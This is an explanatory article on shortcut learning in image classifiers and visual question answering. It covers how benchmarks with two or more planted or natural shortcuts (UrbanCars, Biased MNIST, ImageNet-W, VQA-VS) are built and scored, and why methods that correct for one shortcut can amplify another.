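# Removing several unknown shortcuts at once: why single-bias methods fail and how two-shortcut test sets are designed

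## What is a shortcut, and what changes when a dataset has several?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct label in the training data but not in general. A classifier that relies on one can score well on data resembling its training set but fail on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. Such cues are also called biases, spurious features or confounders. Relying on them is known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its questioners. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect several cases from image classification. One model recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image, and another detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from markers that differed between hospitals.

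The usual teaching example is a classifier that separates water birds from land birds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this task by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of an ocean, a lake or a forest. In the training set, 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land. The background is a shortcut because it usually matches the label but doesn't determine it; a gull in front of a bamboo forest is still a water bird. The core feature, the evidence that does determine the label, is the bird's appearance.

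The task determines which cue counts as the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that if the goal were to recognise habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (water birds do spend time on water) from those introduced by data collection. It illustrates the second kind with a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the water-bird pictures.

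Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average error over the training examples. That objective does not distinguish the bird from its background. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the Waterbirds training images right. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show water birds on land, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by only about 1.2 points. A large network can also memorise the exceptions. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM classified every training image correctly but still did badly on new images of the rare combinations of bird and background.

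To measure that failure, researchers annotate each example with a shortcut label, which records the value of the shortcut it carries (here, water or land). A group is the set of examples that share one combination of class label and shortcut value, which gives Waterbirds four groups. For a water bird, a water background is the common cue, because it agrees with the label as it usually does in training, and a land background is the uncommon cue. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

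worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of accuracy(*g*)

In-distribution data contain the groups in the same proportions as the training set. Out-of-distribution data can differ from the training set in any way, but in this field they mostly contain the same groups in different proportions. The Waterbirds test set has as many water birds on land as on water, because otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues calculated an in-distribution average from it by weighting each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training data. With standard training, this average was 97.3%, while accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

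### How much a method knows about the shortcuts

Methods for removing shortcuts need very different amounts of help, and comparisons that ignore this can mislead. The most demanding require labels for every shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which takes the group of every training example as input and minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. In their tuned comparison, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) extends the labelling requirement to several shortcuts, with *k* known attributes recorded for each example.

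A dataset may have labels for some shortcuts but not others. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) made a dataset to study this case in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. Each image stacks a small photograph, which determines the class, on top of a red or green picture of either a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing. Methods may use labels for digit-or-clothing, but colour labels are reserved for the final test. Models trained in the standard way relied on both cues, and robustness to one did not guarantee robustness to both.

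A method can also be designed for particular kinds of shortcut without using any labels. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) call shortcuts "known" in this sense when someone supplies their number and types. For example, someone who knows that texture is a shortcut can render the training images in other styles without annotating any of them. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) observe that methods described as "annotation-free" often still need a person or a language model to name the shortcut in words, so many of these methods belong in this category too.

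Finally, a method may have neither labels nor a description of the shortcut. A shortcut is strictly unknown only in this setting, which Mertia and colleagues call "bias-unaware". Methods for it commonly guess shortcut labels, called pseudo-labels, from a model's behaviour. For example, a method can train a first model and treat the examples it gets wrong as the ones with uncommon cues. Li and colleagues note that removing shortcuts without any prior assumption is impossible in theory, so these methods need some assumption in place of the missing information.

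Methods that claim to need no shortcut labels may still use them for tuning. Researchers must decide how long to train and how strongly to reweight the rare examples, and they commonly do so by comparing worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a portion of the data kept out of training for this purpose. Computing worst-group accuracy requires shortcut labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues describe this dependence as a common limitation of earlier work and cite a method that infers the rare groups itself but needs group labels for tuning. Li and colleagues also used worst-group validation accuracy to choose when to stop training in their controlled comparison, which included methods built on pseudo-labels.

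Even this seemingly small amount of supervision identifies the shortcut that matters. If the validation set has labels for the background but not for a second cue, tuning will favour models that ignore the background, whether or not they still use the second cue. The Waterbirds validation set is unusually convenient because its designers balanced the backgrounds within each class. Delzer and Bender kept the training correlation in their validation data, as a practitioner with scarce data would have to, and found that model selection was unreliable because so few examples broke the correlation.

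### More shortcuts, smaller groups

Suppose the bird pictures now carry a second shortcut, the photographer's signature, which appears on 95% of the water-bird images and 5% of the land-bird images. Every example then has a class, a background and a signature value, so there are eight groups instead of four. In general, *K* two-valued shortcuts and two classes give 2^(*K*+1) groups. In a side experiment on celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues used five attributes and one label, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still worked fairly well, reaching 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it was given only the one correct attribute. But that dataset has 162,770 training images, and four of the five attributes were distractors rather than real shortcuts.

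The sizes of the groups are a bigger problem than their number. The table assumes that each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time and that the cues are independent within each class. The last column applies the resulting share to a training set the size of Waterbirds.

| Shortcuts | Groups | Share with every cue common | Share with every cue uncommon | Expected images out of 4,795 with every cue uncommon |
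|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95% | 5% | 240 |
| 2 | 8 | 90.25% | 0.25% | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | 85.7% | 0.0125% | 0.6 |

No shortcut helps on the images in the last column. With two shortcuts there would be about twelve such images, perhaps three of them water birds. A method that gives rare groups more weight would depend heavily on those three, which a network can memorise. With three shortcuts the group is probably empty, which leaves nothing to reweight. The table's counts are calculated as if the cues were independent. If uncommon cues tend to occur together, the group will be larger than in the table, and if they tend to exclude each other, it may be empty with only two shortcuts.

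A model that avoids one shortcut can still rely on a second. Suppose a classifier ignores both the bird and the background and answers "water bird" whenever it finds a signature. If the test images have balanced backgrounds but the signatures are still correlated with the label as before, it will score 95% in each of the four bird-and-background groups. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 95%, higher than the 91.4% that group DRO achieved on the real Waterbirds, although it has learned nothing about birds. If the same images are split into eight groups by bird, background and signature, its worst-group accuracy is zero. The example is artificial, but any score that uses labels for only one shortcut can miss a model's reliance on another in the same way.

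### Three senses of "interact"

Papers on several shortcuts often speak of the shortcuts interacting, and the word covers three different things.

Cues can combine in a single prediction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simple model of this, in which a network's output score is the sum of one core part and a separate part for each shortcut. As an invented example, suppose the shape of a water bird adds 1.0 to the score for "water bird", while the background and the signature each add 0.8 when common and subtract 0.8 when uncommon. A positive total gives the right answer. With one uncommon cue the total is 1.0, so the classifier is still right. With two it is −0.6, so the classifier is wrong. A tester who changed only one cue at a time would therefore find no errors. Real networks may not combine cues by simple addition, and a network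 could also learn to respond to a particular pair of cues.

Cues can also compete during training. Once one cue has reduced the training error, little error remains to push the model to learn others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a network learning the XOR rule ("exactly one of these two inputs is on"), where neither input alone reveals the answer. An easy spurious feature competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature inevitably dominates. The theorem covers one shortcut and one core feature. Two shortcuts plausibly compete with each other in much the same way, but that would need its own proof.

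Removing one shortcut can change how much a model relies on another. The bad outcome is amplification, where the model relies on the second shortcut more than it would have under standard training. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up the next. Amplification is worse than leaving the second shortcut in place, since a model that relies on the second shortcut as much as before has still improved by no longer using the first.

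A benchmark with one labelled shortcut can show a core feature and a shortcut combining or competing, and Waterbirds has been used to show both. Such a benchmark cannot show amplification, because that requires measuring the model's reliance on a second cue before and after correcting for the first, and the background is the only shortcut labelled in Waterbirds. If the bird photographs contain another usable cue, a method could double the model's reliance on it and still raise the published score.

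### The single-shortcut habit

In 2022, Li and colleagues complained that most work assumed one shortcut per dataset, and partly in response they introduced UrbanCars, a set of car images with two planted shortcuts. Two years later, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* still listed as an open challenge that many techniques address one shortcut, while real datasets often contain several. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods by considering "a single confounder at a time", though they acknowledged that several can be active at once. In October 2026, Mertia and colleagues found that researchers had relied almost exclusively on single-shortcut benchmarks to test methods that correct large pretrained models without retraining them.

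There are good reasons to study only one shortcut. It is easier to control, annotation is expensive, and Delzer and Bender were already varying the data, the methods and the source of the group labels. Most benchmarks also lack images in which someone has controlled two cues separately and recorded both. The mathematics is not really an obstacle. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that suppressing one shortcut can amplify another, but their formal set-up gives each example one spurious attribute. That attribute could stand for a combination, such as "water background, no signature", without changing the definition of worst-group accuracy.

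## How is a dataset with two controlled shortcuts built and scored?

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to measure separately how much a model relies on each of two shortcuts, which is necessary for detecting amplification. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background scene and a smaller object on the right. The task is to classify the car's body type as "urban" (a sedan or hatchback, for example) or "country" (a truck or van). The two shortcuts are the background and the object, each of which is also either urban or country. The background can be an urban scene, such as an alley or crosswalk, or a country one, such as a forest road or field road. The object can be an urban one, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, or a country one, such as a cow or horse.

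The cars come from Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs sorted into 196 car models. The scenes come from Places, and the hydrants and cows come from LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The designers cut out each car with a segmentation model and scaled it so that the square around it is half as wide as the finished image. The square around the second object is a quarter as wide as the image. They pasted both onto a scene, excluding scenes that already contained people, cars or any of the cue objects, because a stray traffic light, for example, would have added a cue that the labels did not record.

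Sorting 196 car models into urban and country classes was a judgement call, and some of the choices are odd. For example, the 2012 Aston Martin V8 Vantage coupé is classed as an urban car, but the convertible is classed as a country car.

Because the images are built from parts, a tester can also keep the car and change only one cue. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used the original pasting procedure to compare a network's output on the same car with and without a given background or object. The standard UrbanCars scores are cruder because they compare average accuracy across groups of images.

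### Eight groups of very different sizes

Each image has three labels: *y* for the car, *b* for the background and *c* for the co-occurring object. All three take the value urban or country, which gives eight groups. In the training set, each cue agrees with the car 95% of the time:

P(*b* = *y* | *y*) = P(*c* = *y* | *y*) = 0.95

The two cues are also independent given the label, meaning that P(*b*, *c* | *y*) = P(*b* | *y*) × P(*c* | *y*). Among urban cars, for instance, images with a country background are no more likely than the others to contain a cow. There are 8,000 training images, 4,000 per class, so the size of each group is 4,000 × P(*b* | *y*) × P(*c* | *y*).

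| Background | Object | Share of each class | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Uncommon | Common | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 190 |
| Common | Uncommon | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 190 |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 10 |

The cues are independent given the label but correlated across the whole training set, because both usually match the car. They match each other in 90.5% of images. Only 20 of the 8,000 images have two uncommon cues. To give every group equal total weight, a method must weight each of those 20 images 361 times as heavily as an image with two common cues.

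The validation and test sets each contain equal numbers of images from the eight groups, for the same reason as in Waterbirds.

### Why two shortcuts are stronger evidence than one

Suppose a classifier uses the background but not the car. An urban background is 19 times as likely with an urban car as with a country car (0.95 / 0.05), and the classes are equally common, so the odds that the car is urban are 19 to 1. An urban object alone gives the same odds. The two cues are independent given the label, so when both are urban, their odds multiply to 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. When the cues disagree, the odds are even.

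The second shortcut does not make this classifier any more accurate. It is right on the 90.25% of images where both cues are common and on half of the 9.5% where they disagree, which comes to 95%, the same as with one cue. But standard training usually minimises cross-entropy, a measure of error that also depends on how confident the classifier is. The lowest average cross-entropy a classifier can reach without using the car itself is 0.199 with one cue and 0.083 with both, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A network that has learned both shortcuts therefore has much less error left to remove by learning what trucks look like.

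The core feature also has more evidence to outweigh. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple model in which each cue is independent given the label and the classifier is logistic regression. With unlimited data, the classifier adds up its cues as in the earlier water-bird example, weighting each by the logarithm of its odds. As an invented example, suppose the visible shape of the car is right 98% of the time, which gives odds of 49 to 1. This outweighs one misleading cue with odds of 19 to 1, but not two with combined odds of 361 to 1. On the UrbanCars groups, this classifier would be right 98% of the time when one cue was uncommon, because the background and object would cancel out and the prediction would depend only on the car's shape. With both uncommon, it would always be wrong.

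### Four scores instead of one

Li and colleagues report four numbers for each method. Let *A* be the accuracy on a group of test images, averaged over the two classes, with one subscript for the background and one for the object (C for common, U for uncommon). In-distribution accuracy weights the groups by their training shares, as for Waterbirds:

in-distribution accuracy = 0.9025 *A*(C,C) + 0.0475 *A*(U,C) + 0.0475 *A*(C,U) + 0.0025 *A*(U,U)

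The other three scores measure how far accuracy falls from that level:

- background gap = in-distribution accuracy − *A*(U,C)
- object gap = in-distribution accuracy − *A*(C,U)
- joint gap = in-distribution accuracy − *A*(U,U)

Worst-group accuracy would be simpler, but it doesn't show which cue a model relies on. The worst group in this dataset is nearly always one where both the background and the object are uncommon, so a low score could mean that the model relies heavily on either cue or moderately on both.

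Two models with nearly the same worst-group accuracy can rely on the shortcuts very differently, as two published baselines show. Alavi trained a whole network in the standard way and got 20.0% on the worst group. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) trained only a linear classifier on frozen features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, and got 20.4%. Alavi's network was 90.2% accurate when only the background was uncommon and 88.4% accurate when only the object was, so it relied on the two cues about equally. The CLIP-based classifier scored 45.4% and 76.0% in the same two cases, so it depended much more on the background. The balance between the shortcuts therefore depends on the network and how much of it is trained, as well as on the dataset.

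The gaps also lose some information because each one pools urban and country cars. Alavi's network averaged 37.1% when both cues were uncommon and 20.0% on its worst group. If the same class was worst in every run, accuracy on the other class was about 54%. Alavi recommends reporting every combination of cues.

Dropping the labels for one cue causes a different problem, because it merges groups whose scores may differ widely. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on inferring groups from heatmaps of a network's decisions, makes single-shortcut versions of UrbanCars by merging the groups that differ only in the other cue. The score on a merged group then depends on the proportions of the original groups, which nobody has specified. In the standard-training results described below, accuracy is 82.3% when only the background is uncommon and 28.4% when both cues are. Merging these two groups gives 55% accuracy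 on "uncommon background" in the test set's balanced proportions and 80% in the training proportions.

### What standard training does

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the standard way. Its in-distribution accuracy was 97.6%. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points to 82.3% when only the background was uncommon (the background gap), by 11.2 points to 86.4% when only the object was uncommon (the object gap), and by 69.2 points to 28.4% when both were uncommon (the joint gap). The joint gap barely depended on which labels the researchers used to decide when to stop training. It was 68.5 points with background labels alone and 68.8 with object labels alone.

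In the last group, the background and object are still present and both favour the wrong class, so the paper's description of it as having neither shortcut present is slightly misleading. A network that simply had no shortcuts to use could get 50% by guessing.

The joint gap is more than two and a half times the sum of the separate gaps (26.5 points). It would be natural to conclude that the shortcuts reinforce each other and that the network has learned something special about the pair. To check this, one needs the accuracy with both cues common, which follows from the definition of in-distribution accuracy:

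*A*(C,C) = (97.6 − 0.0475 × 82.3 − 0.0475 × 86.4 − 0.0025 × 28.4) / 0.9025 ≈ 99.2%

The next step is to convert accuracies into odds of being right. At 99.2%, the network gets about 122 images right for each one it gets wrong. An uncommon background reduces these odds to 4.65, a factor of 26, and an uncommon object reduces them to 6.35, a factor of 19. If the two factors simply multiplied, the odds with both cues uncommon would be 122 / (26 × 19), or about 0.24, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 20%. The observed accuracy was 28.4%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, and in log-odds the separate falls are 3.27 and 2.95, which add up to 6.22, while the observed joint fall is 5.73. On this scale, the joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects, instead of much larger.

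The same calculation applies to two more runs from Alavi. One is the UrbanCars network above, with 98.5% in-distribution accuracy and gaps of 8.3, 10.1 and 61.4 points. The other uses a version of Waterbirds with a stock-photo watermark as a second shortcut, in which the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the first column of figures and both predictions are calculated from the published scores.

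| Standard training on | Both cues common | Only background uncommon | Only second cue uncommon | Both uncommon, if points add | Both uncommon, if log-odds add | Both uncommon, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars (ResNet-50 above) | 99.2 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 70 | 20 | 28.4 |
| UrbanCars (Alavi's run) | 99.6 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 79 | 20 | 37.1 |
| Waterbirds with watermark | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 90 | 60 | 66.5 |

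In every row, adding the effects in percentage points predicts far too high an accuracy, while adding them in log-odds comes much closer. Alavi tested additivity more directly on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts. The effects of changing one cue at a time in each picture almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the groups with several uncommon cues (R² = 0.996).

The two scales disagree because accuracy has a ceiling. As in the water-bird example, one uncommon cue removes most of the network's margin but causes few errors, and a second cue of similar strength then pushes many images across the class boundary. So a joint gap larger than the sum of the single gaps does not by itself show that the network treats the pair of cues in a special way, and any report of an interaction between shortcuts should state which scale was used.

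The remaining difference isn't good evidence of an interaction either. Log-odds are a natural scale because independent evidence adds up on it, but there are others. If the network's outputs within each group were normally distributed with the same spread, the matching calculation would predict 35%, 42% and 74% for the three rows. All three observed values lie between these predictions and the log-odds ones, so whether the joint effect is slightly more or slightly less than additive depends on which of the two reasonable scales is used.

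Having only two classes also makes the joint gap particularly severe. If the car is urban, an uncommon background or object can only be a country one, so two misleading cues must favour the same wrong answer. With ten classes, the background might point to one wrong answer and the object to another, which would give the core feature a better chance of determining the prediction.

### Earlier datasets made from digits

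Before UrbanCars, *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST, a dataset with several planted shortcuts. Each image has a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties are correlated with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the shape and colour of the distracting figures in the other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. Each property has ten possible values. In training, each property takes the value associated with the digit 70% of the time and otherwise takes one of the other nine at random. In the test set, each property is independent of the digit.

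A 70% cue in Biased MNIST gives about as much evidence against any one alternative as a 95% cue in UrbanCars. A background colour associated with the digit 3 appears behind 70% of 3s and 3.3% of 7s, a ratio of 21 to 1. The datasets differ more in how often the cues fail. An average training image in Biased MNIST has about two uncommon cues out of seven, and two uncommon cues match the same wrong digit only one time in nine.

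Seven ten-valued properties and ten digits make 100 million groups, too many to score separately, so Shrestha and colleagues took each property in turn and compared accuracy on images where it was common with accuracy on the rest. Their standard model was 42.0% accurate on the test set. Its accuracy was 74.6% when the digit's colour was common and 38.7% when it was not, a difference of 35.9 points. For position, the difference was 6.7 points. The researchers suspected that their convolutional network couldn't easily use position, so they added layers that supply coordinates. Across the methods they tested, the range of differences for position then rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points. A planted cue is a shortcut only if the model can use it, which is worth checking before crediting a method with removing it.

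Results on Biased MNIST were also an early sign that correcting for one cue can leave a model's reliance on others unchanged or increase it. When the researchers used background-colour labels to give rare groups more weight, the difference for background colour fell from 31.2 points to 3.1, but the difference for distractor shape rose from 30.0 to 35.6 and overall accuracy fell to 39.0%.

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) made a smaller increase, from one shortcut to two. Its Multi-Color MNIST dataset ties each digit to one colour on the left of the image and another on the right, and the paper reports accuracy for the four combinations of common and uncommon colours. UrbanCars kept essentially the same four-way comparison. Li and colleagues objected that the shortcuts in digit datasets were unrealistic, and the streets and cows in UrbanCars are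 clearly closer to what an image classifier encounters in use. That realism meant going from seven factors down to two, but two are enough to study how correcting one affects the other.

### Limits of the design

UrbanCars images are more realistic than coloured digits, but they are still collages, so the lighting on the car may not match the scene and the cut edges may be visible. The car is always in the centre at a standard size, and the object is always on the right, so a network can learn where to find each cue. This fixed layout may make the shortcuts easier to learn, and easier to remove, than they would be in ordinary photographs. The dataset also includes masks that mark the car and the object, which let a method replace either one cleanly. A method's success with these masks is weak evidence that it would work on photographs without them.

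Treating the two cues as independent simplifies the arithmetic, but independence is unlikely in real data. Fire hydrants are found on streets, so an urban object would normally appear with an urban background, regardless of the car. If the two cues always appeared together, seeing both would still give odds of only 19 to 1, and no training image would show one without the other. Real pairs of cues probably fall between that extreme and the independence in UrbanCars. UrbanCars also makes the two cues equally reliable, so it doesn't test what happens when one is much stronger than the other.

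Finally, the test set is small, though published descriptions disagree about its size. Some give 500 images, while Wang and Lu give 1,000. Each of the eight groups therefore has about 63 or 125 images, or twice as many when the two classes are pooled. For the accuracy of 28.4% with both cues uncommon, the standard error from the choice of test images alone is about 4 points with the smaller test set and 3 with the larger. The joint gap of 69 points is much too large to be explained by errors of that size. The ranking of the two single gaps is less certain, since the background gap was about 4 points larger than the object gap in the original run but about 2 points smaller in Alavi's.

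The log-odds calculation is even more fragile because it depends on the rare errors made when both cues are common. In a test set of 500 images, 99.2% accuracy on that group means one error in 125. A second error would raise the predicted accuracy with both cues uncommon from about 20% to about 32%, above the observed 28.4%. The data are sufficient to rule out simple addition of percentage points, but not to detect a modest interaction on the log-odds scale.

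## How are two-shortcut test sets made from natural images?

UrbanCars contains two cues that its designers chose and pasted in. Ordinary photographs already contain shortcuts, but nobody has labelled them, so a tester can't sort the images into groups. Researchers therefore alter the test images. Some make a separate test set for each suspected cue, while others alter two cues in the same image, as a two-shortcut test set requires.

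### The watermark on the cartons

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 classes, one of which is "carton" (a cardboard box). Many training images in this class have a watermark across the middle, a line of Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact person there. Li and colleagues found that when a ResNet-50 recognised a carton, heatmaps of its decision highlighted the characters. Because the characters lie on top of the box, the heatmaps alone could not show whether the network relied on the characters or the box. None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set has such a watermark, and the network was right on only 48% of them, compared with 76% across all classes.

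Others had noticed the watermark before Li and colleagues presented it as their discovery. *Mark My Words* (2023) credits Anders and colleagues with linking the watermark's characters to the carton class. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) also describes earlier work that found that VGG16, an older image network, used them to recognise cartons. Li and colleagues added a test that anyone can run on any ImageNet classifier.

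ImageNet-W adds a watermark to every ImageNet validation image, printing the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times across the middle in half-transparent white. Two measures compare a model's accuracy with and without the watermark. One is the drop in accuracy across all 1,000 classes, and the other, the carton gap, is the rise in accuracy on cartons. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each carton image accounts for two percentage points of accuracy in the carton gap.

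The watermark lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on images of cartons by 40 points, or 20 more images classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the main set of models that Li and colleagues tested. In the same test on ImageNetV2, a separately collected set of images for the same classes, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.1 points.

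How far accuracy falls depends heavily on the watermark's text. With the same network, Korean text lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, the English word "shortcut" by 6.4, the Chinese numerals from one to six by 6.1 and Japanese text by 2.7. Li and colleagues chose the version with the largest effect, which also looks most like the watermarks in the training images. They conclude that the watermark's presence matters, rather than its content. Its meaning probably doesn't matter, but the drops vary tenfold, which suggests that the shapes of the characters do.

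A watermark also hides part of the object. On a standard 224-pixel-square image, the six characters occupy a band 36 pixels high and almost as wide as the image, about 15% of its area, though their thin strokes cover much less. Japanese text across a similar band lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 2.7 points, so hidden detail is unlikely to explain most of the 26.7-point drop.

For some other models, it may explain nearly all of the fall. The original version of CLIP lost 4.4 points on ImageNet-W, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points. That probability would have risen far more if the model had been mistaking those images for cartons. The carton gap is better evidence in such cases, because hiding part of a box should not make it easier to recognise. CLIP's carton gap was 12 points, which is evidence of a shortcut but amounts to only six images.

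### Separate tests for watermark, texture and background

Li and colleagues combined ImageNet-W with existing tests for two other cues. For texture, they used Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the styles of paintings, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons, embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. For background, they used ImageNet-9, which merges many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

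Both versions of the background test paste a cut-out object onto a new background. The background comes from an image of the same class in Mixed-Same and from an image of a random class in Mixed-Rand. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions, so any harm done by cutting and pasting should largely cancel out.

ResNet-50 lost 69.0 points on Stylized ImageNet, 56.0 on ImageNet-R and 5.5 on the background test. Repainting an entire picture changes it much more than swapping the background does, so we can't conclude from these drops that the model relied on texture more than ten times as heavily as on backgrounds. The suite is better for comparing models on one test at a time.

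Li and colleagues made this comparison for large pretrained models, which many researchers hoped would be less prone to shortcuts. The table shows a selection, grouped by network design, including vision transformers (ViT) and RegNet, a convolutional design. SEER was trained on a billion Instagram images and SWAG on 3.6 billion. The "model soup" averages the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one network, and MAE is trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Accuracies are in per cent and changes are in percentage points. The accuracies on stylised images are calculated from the published falls in accuracy.

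| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Fall with watermark | Carton gap | Accuracy on stylised images | Fall on stylised images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet, standard | 80.9 | 14.2 | 32 | 11.6 | 69.3 | 6.4 |
| RegNet, SEER | 83.4 | 6.5 | 18 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 7.1 |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 75.9 | 8.7 | 34 | 18.8 | 57.2 | 6.9 |
| ViT-B/32, model soup | 80.0 | 7.9 | 24 | 20.3 | 59.7 | 7.8 |
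| ViT-B/16, standard | 81.1 | 6.7 | 26 | 18.5 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG with only the last layer retrained | 81.9 | 7.8 | 18 | 14.6 | 67.3 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 83.7 | 4.6 | 24 | 18.5 | 65.2 | 4.5 |
| ViT-L/16, standard | 79.7 | 6.1 | 34 | 18.2 | 61.4 | 6.5 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 76.6 | 4.5 | 12 | 15.3 | 61.3 | 3.7 |

Several pretrained models relied less on one cue and apparently more on another. With the watermark, SEER's accuracy fell less than half as much as the standard RegNet's, but it fell more on the other two tests. Li and colleagues count any such increase as amplification. They use the word more loosely than someone comparing one model before and after a correction would, because these networks also differ in their training data and methods.

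Some of the increases aren't convincing even in this looser sense. MAE's accuracy fell 2.6 points more than the standard network's on stylised images, but only because MAE started from a higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. Both were 18.5% accurate on the stylised images. The model soup also had a larger fall than its standard counterpart, even though it was more accurate on stylised images. This objection applies less to the background gap, because both of its accuracies are measured on pasted images.

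SWAG is a stronger example. With only its last layer retrained, its background gap was nearly twice that of the standard network, and its accuracy on stylised images was about four points lower. Yet its drop on ImageNet-R was only 19.8 points, compared with 50.4 for the standard network. SWAG therefore did worse than the standard network on one texture test and better on the other. The billions of Instagram images used to train it probably include many drawings and cartoons, which would help with ImageNet-R without making the model less dependent on texture overall.

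CLIP had smaller gaps than the standard ViT-L on every test, though its ordinary accuracy was lower. Its remaining carton gap may come from its training data. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton images in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train other versions of CLIP. Those versions had carton gaps of 12 to 16 points.

These results were published in 2023 and cover models released in 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapts ImageNet-W and covers CLIP and two newer models, SigLIP and DINOv2. However, it compares methods of removing a concept from a model's internal representation of an image, so it doesn't update the 2023 figures.

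### Selecting test examples instead of editing them

Separate tests can be made by selecting examples, without editing images. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) does this for visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a picture. Its benchmark, VQA-VS, has nine test sets of examples whose correct answer differs from the one a cue usually suggests. The best-known earlier benchmark, VQA-CP v2, tested only one shortcut, the link between question type and answer. For instance, a model can often answer a question starting "what sport" correctly with "tennis" without using the picture.

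VQA-VS covers four kinds of cue in the question, two in the image and three that combine them. The simplest are the question type, a keyword in the question and a key object in the picture. To choose the keyword, Si and colleagues calculated how strongly each word *w* was associated with the answer *a*:

association(*w*, *a*) = log [ *f*(*w*, *a*) / (*f*(*w*) × *f*(*a*) / *K*) ]

Here *f* is the number of examples containing a word, an answer or both, and *K* is the total number of examples. The value is high when the word and answer occur together more often than by chance.

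They then grouped the test examples by cue. For example, all questions with the keyword "banana" formed one group. They kept the groups whose answers were uneven enough and selected the examples with rare answers. If most answers about the colour of bananas were "yellow", a question about a green banana would go into the keyword test set. This method doesn't alter any pictures or questions, so it avoids visible edges and hidden objects. However, examples with rare answers may be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue.

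UpDn, a standard model for the task, was 65.2% accurate on ordinary test questions, but 32.4% on the question-type set, 33.4% on the key-object set and 45.1% on the keyword set. LMH, a method designed to correct for question type, had raised UpDn's accuracy from 41.6% to 52.0% on an earlier benchmark, VQA-CP v2. On VQA-VS, it raised the question-type score by only 0.9 points and lowered the scores on six of the nine sets. Si and colleagues argue that VQA-CP v2 was easy to exploit because its test answers were almost the reverse of its training answers.

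However, the lower scores don't show that LMH increased reliance on the other cues. LMH also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 65.2% to 56.9%, so the gap between ordinary and selected questions narrowed on all nine sets. On the keyword set, for example, accuracy fell, but the gap also fell, from 20.1 points to 12.9. As with the model soup on stylised images, the gap and the accuracy support opposite conclusions, so readers need both to interpret the result.

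Whether another method, SSL, beat UpDn depended on the validation data. When Si and colleagues used the altered test sets to choose which version of each model to keep, SSL beat UpDn by 0.2 points on average. When they used ordinary validation data, SSL scored 1.2 points lower than UpDn.

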